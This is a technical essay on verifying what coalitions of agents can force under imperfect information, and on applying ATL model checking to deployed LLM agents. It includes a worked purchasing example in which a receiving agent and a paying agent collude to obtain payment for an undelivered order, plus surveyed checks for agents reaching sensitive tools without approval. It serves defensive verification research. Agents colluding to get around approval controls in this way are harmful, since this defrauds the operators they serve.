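When this happens, the 2022 framework builds an automaton that accepts the paths on which the temporal goal is undefined. It uses this automaton to find the "failure" states responsible and refines the abstract model there. The whole procedure is sound but incomplete.

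Refinement could extend this method to the memory gap. Before any refinement, a confirmed attack corresponds to a memoryless strategy, because reaching an unsafe state under perfect information requires no memory. In version 1, however, a refinement could separate A2 from B2 without giving the agent any information it lacks, because the agent remembers A1 or B1, and the refined model would then reveal the attack. In version 2, the same split would be unsound.

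This method also cannot resolve cases in the ignorance gap under the standard definition of a "must" transition, which requires the transition to be possible from every merged state. If the opponents can keep an abstract play safe using only such transitions, they can also do so in the full model, even against a coalition that sees the true state. A perfect-information check would therefore give the same negative answer.

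### Bounds for memoryless strategies and richer truth values

The fixpoint method of Jamroga and colleagues considers only agents without memory. It is fast because it does not search through all memoryless strategies. Instead, it computes a lower bound on what these agents can achieve and uses what they could achieve with perfect information as the upper bound. Both bounds also hold for agents with recall, but the method cannot settle cases where a coalition succeeds only with recall or only with perfect information.

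*Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) allows truth values other than true and false. These can represent missing evidence about an atom or a contradiction between two sources, both in the model and in the verdict, so the framework suits models whose labels are uncertain. It extends to imperfect information but does not change what agents can see or remember, so it does not close either gap.

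Another option is to drop the requirement that strategies be uniform. Belardinelli and colleagues note that ATL model checking then takes polynomial time, with or without recall. The drawback is that an agent may act differently in states it cannot tell apart.

The table compares the methods on attack formulas and includes the pooled bound, which assumes that coalition members share all their observations.

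| Method | What it gives up | Can it find attacks in the memory gap? | Can it recognise safe systems in the ignorance gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-models | some look-alike states | no | no |
| Bounded recall | older observations | yes, all of them, if the bound keeps rising | no |
| Three-valued abstraction | differences between merged states | only through refinement | no |
| Fixpoint bounds | memory for the lower bound, partial observation for the upper | no | no |
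| Pooled bound | the separation between members' observations | only for coalitions with one member | yes, if the pooled coalition also lacks the information |

For a system that relies on a secret, the pooled bound is therefore the only method in the table that can show the secret works.

### The random models

Catta and colleagues tested their tool on randomly generated models with 10 to 50 states and 2 to 8 agents. They varied the level of imperfect information from 0%, where every agent can tell all states apart, to 100%, where no agent can tell any two apart. At each level they generated 10,000 models, some structured like the rover mission, and they also varied the complexity of the formulas. The tool gave a definite verdict in almost 80% of cases, and the level of imperfect information made no visible difference.

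This figure is hard to interpret because Catta and colleagues do not report how many verdicts were ⊤ and how many ⊥, or how many a simpler check would also have reached. A perfect-information check combined with a memoryless check might have done as well or better.

The lack of variation is surprising. At the 0% level, the printed procedure would always give a definite verdict, because it detects that the agents have perfect information and runs an exact check. The rate there was 80%, which suggests that the test skipped this step. Catta and colleagues describe the test as measuring the CTL* phase, which would be consistent with that. This phase can fail even under perfect information, for example when a formula is false at every state but its version with the path quantifier E is true.

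Definite verdicts should be rare at the 100% level, where each sub-model keeps a single ordinary state, but their rate does not drop. The start-state error could explain this if the program contains it. With the error repaired, a sub-model could return ⊥ only if the start state were a trap by itself. The program must differ from the printed algorithm in at least one way, because the printed splitting loop would produce 2⁴⁹ (about 560 trillion) sets for a model with 50 indistinguishable states.

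On the same models, checking formulas on sub-models takes about 70% of the tool's running time when information is nearly perfect. With no information, the runtime monitors take about 90%, because the tool runs them again for each of many small sub-models. A verifier who only wants to know what the coalition can force could skip the monitors, since they never change a "?" into a definite verdict.

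A better test would use formulas about a single agent, for which exact answers are available. For example, in the voting model with one voter and one waiting step, the coercer's largest look-alike set has three states. By Jamroga and Knapik's result, the game for the exact check is therefore at most about eight times the size of the model. Researchers could also generate the test models from a specification. Niewiadomski, Kacprzak and colleagues built MsATL, which combines the ATL model checkers MCMAS and STV with constraint solvers and can produce small games that satisfy a given formula. Running each method on small games in the memory gap would show directly what it misses.

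### The voting benchmark

Catta and colleagues also compared their tool with bounded recall and abstraction refinement. The voting benchmark has two voters, a coercer and 6, 8 or 10 waiting steps before the coercer decides on punishments. The formula θ2 is meant to express that the voters together can avoid punishment. Times are in seconds, with a limit of two hours.

| Waiting steps | Bounded recall, bounds 7 to 13 | Abstraction refinement | Sub-models |
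|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | ⊥ in 2.8 to 18.1 | ⊥ in 135.3 | ⊥ in 3,294.3 |
| 8 | undefined at bound 7 in 3.2; ⊥ at higher bounds in 6.8 to 18.5 | ⊥ in 139.1 | ⊥ in 3,851.6 |
| 10 | no answer within two hours | ⊥ in 143.6 | ⊥ in 4,263.9 |

The sub-model method took 55 to 71 minutes, which is 24 to 30 times as long as abstraction refinement. Bounded recall was much faster than both when it finished.

None of these methods is necessary for θ2, however, because a single perfect-information check on the full model is enough to establish ⊥. The coercer acts last and can punish anyone, so the voters cannot prevent punishment even if they see everything.

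The printed formula describes a different goal, in which the coercer always punishes voters who refuse to give proof and never punishes voters who give it. This does not affect the verdict, because the coercer can also spare a voter who refused or punish one who gave proof.

The goal explains the bounds at which the bounded-recall tool succeeds. The tool can return ⊥ only if it finds a strategy by which the coercer violates the goal, and that strategy requires the coercer to remember who gave proof. The bound must be at least one more than the number of waiting steps, so bound 7 works for 6 steps but not for 8. A perfect-information check doesn't need such a bound because it only has to show that the voters cannot succeed.

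The sub-model tool's long running time is puzzling. In the printed one-voter model, only the coercer has look-alike states, and the coercer does not appear in θ2. If the same were true with two voters, the procedure would run one perfect-information check and generate no smaller sub-models. The tested model may contain other look-alike states, perhaps because the voters cannot see each other's choices, but Catta and colleagues do not list any.

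The timeouts for bounded recall at 10 waiting steps are also odd. At bound 7, the tool took 3.2 seconds for 8 steps but more than two hours for 10. In the 2022 tests, it took about three minutes to check a nearly identical formula for three voters, 8 steps and bound 11. The timeouts may therefore come from how the larger model was set up rather than from a limit of the method.

### The rover benchmark

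On the rover mission, the sub-model tool was faster than abstraction refinement and gave a definite verdict for every formula. Besides φ1 to φ3, the test included

φ4 = ⟨⟨rover, mechanic⟩⟩F *wheels*,

where *wheels* is true when the mechanic has picked the wheels for the check. The table gives verdicts and times in seconds. Its last column shows which simple check would settle each formula as printed.

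| Formula | Bounded recall, bound 1 | Abstraction refinement | Sub-models | Sufficient simple check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | undefined, 0.54 | ⊥, 2.01 | ⊥, 1.03 | perfect information |
| φ2 | ⊤, 0.69 | ⊤, 3.15 | ⊤, 0.91 | neither |
| φ3 | undefined, 1.35 | ⊥, 2.10 | ⊥, 0.85 | perfect information |
| φ4 | ⊤, 0.03 | undefined, 4.78 | ⊤, 0.36 | memoryless |

Perfect information does not help with φ1, where the mechanic can decline, or with φ3, which requires a state that does not exist. φ4 needs no memory, because the mechanic can pick the wheels in the first step.

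Catta and colleagues added φ4 to show that their method can succeed where abstraction refinement fails. Refinement probably fails because abstraction merges the three states for the arm, the mast and the wheels. *Wheels* is true in only one of them, so its value in the merged state is undefined. A sub-model can keep the wheels state by itself. Removing states does differ from merging them in this way, but a memoryless check on the full model also gives ⊤ for φ4.

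φ2 is therefore the only formula in the two benchmarks that could test what the sub-models contribute. As printed, it requires memory, so a memoryless check cannot confirm it, and a positive answer under perfect information would not be reliable. However, φ2 does not favour sub-models over abstraction. Merging the three component states leaves the rest of the mission unchanged and the rover keeps its memory, so a check on the abstract model can also confirm φ2.

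The results for bounded recall do not match its definitions. At bound 1, φ1 should be false because the mechanic can prevent the goal of φ1 by always declining, which requires no memory. φ3 should also be false, because no path satisfies its goal. The tool reportedly returned "undefined" for both. At bound 2, it exceeded two hours on all four formulas, although a model with eleven states has at most 132 histories of one or two states. In the shell game, the same tool handled 8,821 reachable histories in just over a minute. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that bounded recall cannot decide these formulas. The timeouts do not matter for φ2 and φ4, because a definite result at bound 1 remains valid at every higher bound.

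### Why bounded recall reports φ2 as true

Catta and colleagues write that φ2 is false for memoryless strategies, yet their table lists ⊤ for bounded recall with bound 1. Either of two possible explanations would account for this difference.

One is that the tool checked a different formula. According to the 2022 article, the bounded-recall tool accepts only ATL, and φ2 is not in ATL because its inner part, ⟨⟨rover⟩⟩F(*picture* ∧ F *ready*), has two temporal operators after one strategic operator. The most natural ATL version adds another strategic operator:

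⟨⟨rover, mechanic⟩⟩F(*ready* ∧ ⟨⟨rover⟩⟩F(*picture* ∧ ⟨⟨rover⟩⟩F *ready*))

In this version, the rover can choose a new strategy after taking the picture. It can use one memoryless strategy to take the picture at s6 and another to drive back from s6, so the formula is true without memory.

The other explanation is an extra state in the definition of bounded recall. Both the 2018 and the 2022 article define a strategy with bound n on histories of at most n states, but apply it to the last n + 1 states once a play is longer than n states. With bound 1, the rover would see its current state and the one before. At s6 it could take a picture if it came from s4 and drive back if it came from s5, which would make φ2 true as printed.

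The earlier tests do not show whether the program has this extra state, because none used a bound at which it would change the result. In the shell game with 20 waiting steps, a program that follows the definition needs bound 21, and one with the extra state needs bound 20. The published runs used bounds 17 and 21. In the voting tests with 6 waiting steps, the two programs need bounds 7 and 6 respectively, and the published runs used 5 and 7.

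The restriction to ATL is the more likely cause, since the tool could not have accepted φ2 as printed. The restriction also affects the sub-model tool. Catta and colleagues describe its input as an ATL formula and check it with MCMAS, so they probably also entered an ATL version of φ2, although they do not say which. If they used the version above, a memoryless check would have given the same ⊤.

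For ATL formulas, sub-models add nothing to the memoryless and perfect-information checks, so a tool that accepts only ATL cannot demonstrate the method's own contribution, either on the rover or on random models. The hand calculation for φ2 remains correct, but no published run clearly shows the method confirming a goal that neither check confirms.

### Scale

The largest reported test is an extended rover mission with several rovers and mechanics. The tool took about ten minutes for a model with 300 states on a laptop with a four-core processor and 16 GB of memory. Catta and colleagues do not report the formula, the verdict or the number of look-alike states for this run.

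The number of sub-models depends on which states look alike to the agents, not on the total number of states, so the running time for one model with 300 states is weak evidence of how long other models of that size would take.

Models also grow quickly as agents are added. One rover mission has 11 states, but two independent missions have 121 joint states, and three have 1,331. The larger tests reportedly include dozens of agents, so their models must restrict how the agents' states can combine.

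## Applying the method to deployed AI agents

All of these checks start from a finished game model. For agents built on large language models, an analyst has to write that model first. Such an agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly picks a tool, such as a database query or a payment form, and reads the result. To find out whether a group of these agents can force a breach, the analyst must supply:

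- a finite set of states;
- the actions each agent can take in each state;
- what each agent observes;
- what everyone outside the coalition may do;
- a label for the unsafe states.

The analyst doesn't need to know what the agents want or how they usually behave, because the attack formula is true if any strategy succeeds. Other methods need such assumptions. For example, *Lean4Agent* (2026) verifies a workflow by assuming that each language-model step can produce a suitable result whenever its preconditions hold. This is reasonable for finding design errors, but it doesn't cover models that misbehave.

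### States and actions

An agent's complete state includes every word it has read and written, so there are far too many possible states to list. The analyst keeps only the facts relevant to the safety property, but the resulting model can still be large.

One starting point is a workflow graph, whose nodes are steps such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts these graphs automatically from four agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK). One of its checks deletes all the approval nodes and looks for a remaining path to a sensitive tool. If there is one, an agent may be able to use the tool without approval. This is a reachability check, like EF *unsafe*.

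The tool checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. It found that 55% of 18 test workflows violated an approval policy, but Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves, so this figure doesn't show how common such violations are in practice. Each result applies only to the graph that was checked, so a graph that changes while the system runs has to be checked again. To turn the graph into a game model, the analyst still has to add what each agent sees and who controls each branch.

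Models can also be built from recorded runs. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) turned runs from twelve public datasets into finite automata with one state per type of activity, plus a start state. The automata have only 7 to 43 states. On the benchmark tau2-bench, a single automaton could reproduce the runs of four language models, which suggests that the tools and tasks shape the possible sequences of activities more than the choice of language model does.

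These automata do not separate an agent's choices from the responses of its surroundings, and they omit anything that never occurred in a run. The construction also discards a transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state. This may do little harm for predicting typical behaviour, but a safety claim can depend on a rare transition. Cho and colleagues calculate that about 693 runs of one coding agent would reveal, with 95% probability, every transition that occurs in at least 1% of runs, but no number of runs can reveal actions that an agent could take but never does.

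In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) use a language model to sort raw commands and outputs into categories. They then learn a Markov chain, a model with a probability for each transition, from 20 runs per task. They note that a related algorithm could learn decision models with an "environment-centric view", which would be closer to a game model. For now, recorded runs are most useful for testing the game model. If a run has no counterpart in the game model, the model lacks a state or an action.

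The software that decides which tool calls go through is a better source for the list of actions. In *Agentao* (2026), a runtime system for agents, a permission function takes the tool, its arguments, the current state and the policy, and returns "allow", "prompt" or "deny". A game model requires an agent to have the same actions in states it can't tell apart, but the software may allow a call in one of these states and deny it in another. The analyst should therefore treat the attempted call as the action and a refusal as one possible outcome. A refusal then gives the agent information about the state, and the model has to include that information.

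When a policy changes, *Progent* (2025) uses a constraint solver to check whether the new policy allows only tool calls that the old one allowed. If so, an earlier finding that the coalition cannot force a breach still holds, provided that a refused call has the same effect as some action already in the model, such as waiting. If the new policy allows more, the analyst has to check again whether the coalition can force a breach.

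Permission rules describe the real system only if the software enforces them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews permission systems, eleven of which have formally grounded specifications, and finds none with a proof that its enforcement is correct. *FAVA* (2026) checks a finite graph of permissions for forbidden flows, such as secret data reaching the network. Its guarantee covers the graph but not the steps that built it from natural language, which may have missed something.

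### What agents remember and share

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used models with windows of about 128,000 and 262,000 tokens (word fragments). If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the smaller window holds the last 64 steps, which corresponds to a recall bound of 64. But an agent that can write to a file or read its own log can keep a fact for much longer.

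Perfect recall is the cautious assumption for attack formulas, because it may overstate the agents' memory, and extra memory can only help the coalition. The same assumption is risky for a requirement about defenders, because a controller might need to remember something that has already dropped out of its context window.

Shared logs pool the agents' observations. The pooled check therefore gives the exact answer for a team that works from one transcript, provided every member reads it before each action, and approximation is unnecessary.

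Agents that share a store can still work from out-of-date data. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, calls this fault "stale generation" and models agents that read from a shared store, generate text for some time and then write back. For such a team, the pooled check gives only an upper bound on what it can achieve.

Verification is hard when agents have private inboxes or tools, because some facts then reach only some members of a coalition. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes partial observation with perfect recall as the realistic case, because agents do not see each other's internal reasoning. But hidden reasoning alone does not make verification hard. A joint strategy specifies in advance what each member does after each observation, so members who receive the same information can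 work out one another's actions.

The model also has to include the members' messages and any side effects that could carry information between them.

### When details are uncertain

An analyst will rarely know every detail of a real system. To support a claim that no attack exists, the cautious choices are to:

- include an action that the coalition might have;
- let its members distinguish states that they might be able to tell apart;
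- leave out an option that the opponents might not have;
- label a state as unsafe if it might be.

Each choice can only make it easier for the coalition to force a breach. If the attack formula is false under these choices, it is also false in the more restrictive versions of the model. To confirm an attack, the analyst should make the opposite choices.

*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead makes uncertainty about the transitions part of the verification problem, for agents with partial observation and bounded memory. Its logic includes probabilities, which suits language models because their output is usually partly random.

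No method can account for an action or channel that is missing from the model. A small example shows how much a single omission can matter.

### A purchasing case with ten states

A company has two open orders, A and B. A receiving agent files receipts for deliveries, a paying agent requests payments, and an approval service decides whether to pay. The safety property is "no payment without a matching delivery". Each case has three steps:

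1. The supplier delivers one of the two orders.
2. The receiving agent files a receipt for A or B, which may be false.
3. The paying agent requests payment for A or B. The approval service pays if the request matches the receipt and otherwise closes the case.

| Stage | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Start | both orders are open | 1 |
| Delivery | A has arrived, or B has arrived | 2 |
| Receipt | each delivery combined with each receipt | 4 |
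| End | paid for the delivered order, paid for the missing order, or closed | 3 |

The model has ten states. The receiving agent sees everything. The paying agent knows which stage the case has reached, but not which order arrived or what the receipt shows, so it can't tell the two delivery states apart, or the four receipt states. The supplier is the only opponent. The approval service follows a fixed rule, so it is part of the transition function. Rules from real payment systems would also go there, such as the prevention of replayed payments in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (2026) describes.

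The atom *unsafe* is true only in the state where the service has paid for the missing order. The attack formula is

⟨⟨receiving agent, paying agent⟩⟩F *unsafe*

The formula is false. The supplier may have delivered whichever order the paying agent names, and then neither receipt leads to a payment for the missing order. An exhaustive search can confirm this because every case ends after three steps. The receiving agent has four strategies and the paying agent has two, and all eight combinations fail.

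The system is safe only because the paying agent lacks information. Any of three small changes would make the attack formula true:

- **The payment form shows the receipt.** The receiving agent files a receipt for the missing order, and the paying agent requests payment for whatever the form shows.
- **The service allows retries.** The receiving agent again files a receipt for the missing order. The paying agent requests payment for B and, if the service refuses, for A.
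- **The receiving agent can wait.** If A arrives, it files a receipt for B at once. If B arrives, it waits one step and then files a receipt for A. The paying agent can tell from the delay which order to name.

The third change adds one action, waiting, and no states. An analyst who overlooked this action would wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

A more robust design compares each payment request with the warehouse's delivery record, which neither agent can alter. The agents then cannot reach the unsafe state, whatever information they have or share.

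The unsafe label also has to refer to the delivery itself. If the analyst instead labelled a state as unsafe when the service had paid without a matching receipt, the attack formula would be false in all the versions that compare requests with receipts, including the three with an attack, because the service never makes such a payment in those versions.

The opponents' options can mislead the analyst too. If the supplier could also deliver both orders, the formula would be false even with the receipt on the form, because the coalition could not guarantee a payment for a missing order when no order might be missing. To find the attack, the analyst would have to start the check from a state in which one order is missing.

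Language models can help write formulas, but their translations need checking. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning, although 96.1% had valid syntax. For linear temporal logic, which describes single paths, the share with the right meaning ranged from 44.4% to 86.11%, depending on how the tool resolved ambiguities. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) extends this work to ATL and ATL*, where a translation also has to identify the right coalition.

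Scale is a further problem, because the number of sub-models grows much faster than the number of states. Two purchasing cases side by side have up to 100 joint states and three have up to 1,000, compared with 300 states in the largest reported test of the sub-model tool. One case has 2 · 4 = 8 sub-models, but two cases have 8¹², or about 69 billion, if the same paying agent handles both and all 100 joint states are in the model. Checking them all at one millisecond each would take more than two years.

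### The order of checks

The analyst should first test EF *unsafe*, which settles the question if it is false. If it is true, the analyst can run the checks in this order:

| Check | Result | What the analyst may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled observation | no forced breach | There is no attack, even if members share all they observe. |
| Pooled observation | forced breach | There is an attack if members really do share everything before each action. Otherwise, the question is open. |
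| Memoryless strategies | forced breach | There is an attack, and the check provides a strategy. |
| Memoryless strategies | no forced breach | The question is open, because an attack may need memory. |
| Sub-models | ⊤ | The coalition can achieve the goal. |
| Sub-models | ⊥, with the start state retained | The coalition cannot achieve the goal. |
| Sub-models | ? | The question is open. |
| Bounded recall | true or false | The answer also holds for perfect recall. |
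| Bounded recall | undefined | The question is open, and a higher bound may settle it. |

All of these conclusions apply only to the model and to guaranteed success.

The pooled check comes first because it can rule out an attack even if the analyst has missed a channel between the members. If the members' observations are hard to determine, a perfect-information check is faster and even more robust.

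The memoryless check comes second because the agents can carry out any attack it finds. In the purchasing case with the receipt on the form, it finds a strategy that leads to the unsafe state on every path.

This check can still take a lot of computation when the input is a compact description of the system, as it is for MCMAS. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that if strategies are memoryless and the coalition must know that its strategy works, checking goals one step ahead in such systems is as hard in the worst case as checking the whole of ATL.

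The analyst can skip the sub-models for a plain attack formula and keep them for goals with several stages, such as getting an unmatched payment through and then a second one:

⟨⟨receiving agent, paying agent⟩⟩F(*unsafe* ∧ XF *second unmatched payment*)

The model would need more states for the second payment. Checking this formula also requires a tool for ATL\*. *ATL\*AS* (2025) presents one for perfect-recall strategies, which might work here.

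Bounded recall comes last because each increase in the bound enlarges the model. The purchasing case gives these results for the different approval rules:

| Version | Pooled observation | Memoryless strategies | Sub-models | Bounded recall | Is there an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service checks the warehouse record | no breach | not needed | not needed | not needed | no |
| Form shows the receipt | breach | breach | not needed | not needed | yes |
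| Hidden receipt, retries allowed | breach | no breach | ? | true at bound 2 | yes |
| Hidden receipt, receiving agent can wait | breach | no breach | ? | true at bound 3 | yes |
| Hidden receipt, one attempt, no waiting | breach | no breach | ? | undefined at every bound | no |

With retries, the paying agent only has to remember whether it has just seen the payment form, but with waiting it has to look back one more step to notice the delay.

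In the last row, none of the four checks can establish that the system is safe. The exhaustive search can, because the case ends after three steps. The exact algorithms for ordered observations can too, because the receiving agent sees everything the paying agent sees.

In a larger system, both exact methods may be unavailable. The analyst can then ask for a different design, such as one that checks payments against the warehouse record. This moves the system from the last row to the first, where a simple check is enough and the result does not depend on keeping the agents apart.

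### What researchers have verified so far

Most published work on verifying language-model agents concerns single agents or fixed workflows. Dantas and colleagues found only two studies of multi-agent verification among the 38 they reviewed. One combines several robots into a single automaton and checks formulas about its runs. The other, AgentVerify, treats the language model as a source of arbitrary choices within one finite-state machine and checks formulas in CTL. Neither study uses ATL or ATL*, so they don't determine what a particular coalition can force.

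The models are also small. According to the survey, one system that checks agents' plans against temporal formulas handles plans of 5 to 30 actions. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) defines 30 temporal properties for a host agent and the life cycle of its tasks, but lists automatically deriving models from code as future work.

Khan completed 274 machine-checked proof obligations about agents that share data, and reproduced a fault in ByteDance's agent software deer-flow in which one update silently overwrites another. These proofs address the narrower question of how reads and writes are ordered, not what the agents could achieve by cooperating.

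Other researchers check recorded or live behaviour. *AgentLTL* (2026) scores an agent's tool calls against temporal rules, such as a rule that the agent must retrieve evidence before answering. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) applies a temporal logic with time limits and data values to tool-call traces from the AgentDojo and STAC benchmarks. Such monitors can detect when a run breaks a rule, but they cannot show that a coalition is unable to break it.

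*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) discusses ATL* and reports no known work that connects the formal verification of multi-agent systems with language-model agents to check whether the agents follow negotiation protocols. It checks individual messages at runtime because this is more practical for a live system, although it proves less. Work on the logics themselves continues, for example in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026).

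A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no published ATL* check of deployed language-model agents. Existing tools have already handled models larger than the purchasing model, so size alone does not explain this. The harder task is to obtain a model that includes every relevant action, observation and channel of a real system. Existing tools can extract parts of such a model, such as workflow graphs, permission rules and sequences of past actions, but an analyst still has to determine by hand what each agent can observe.
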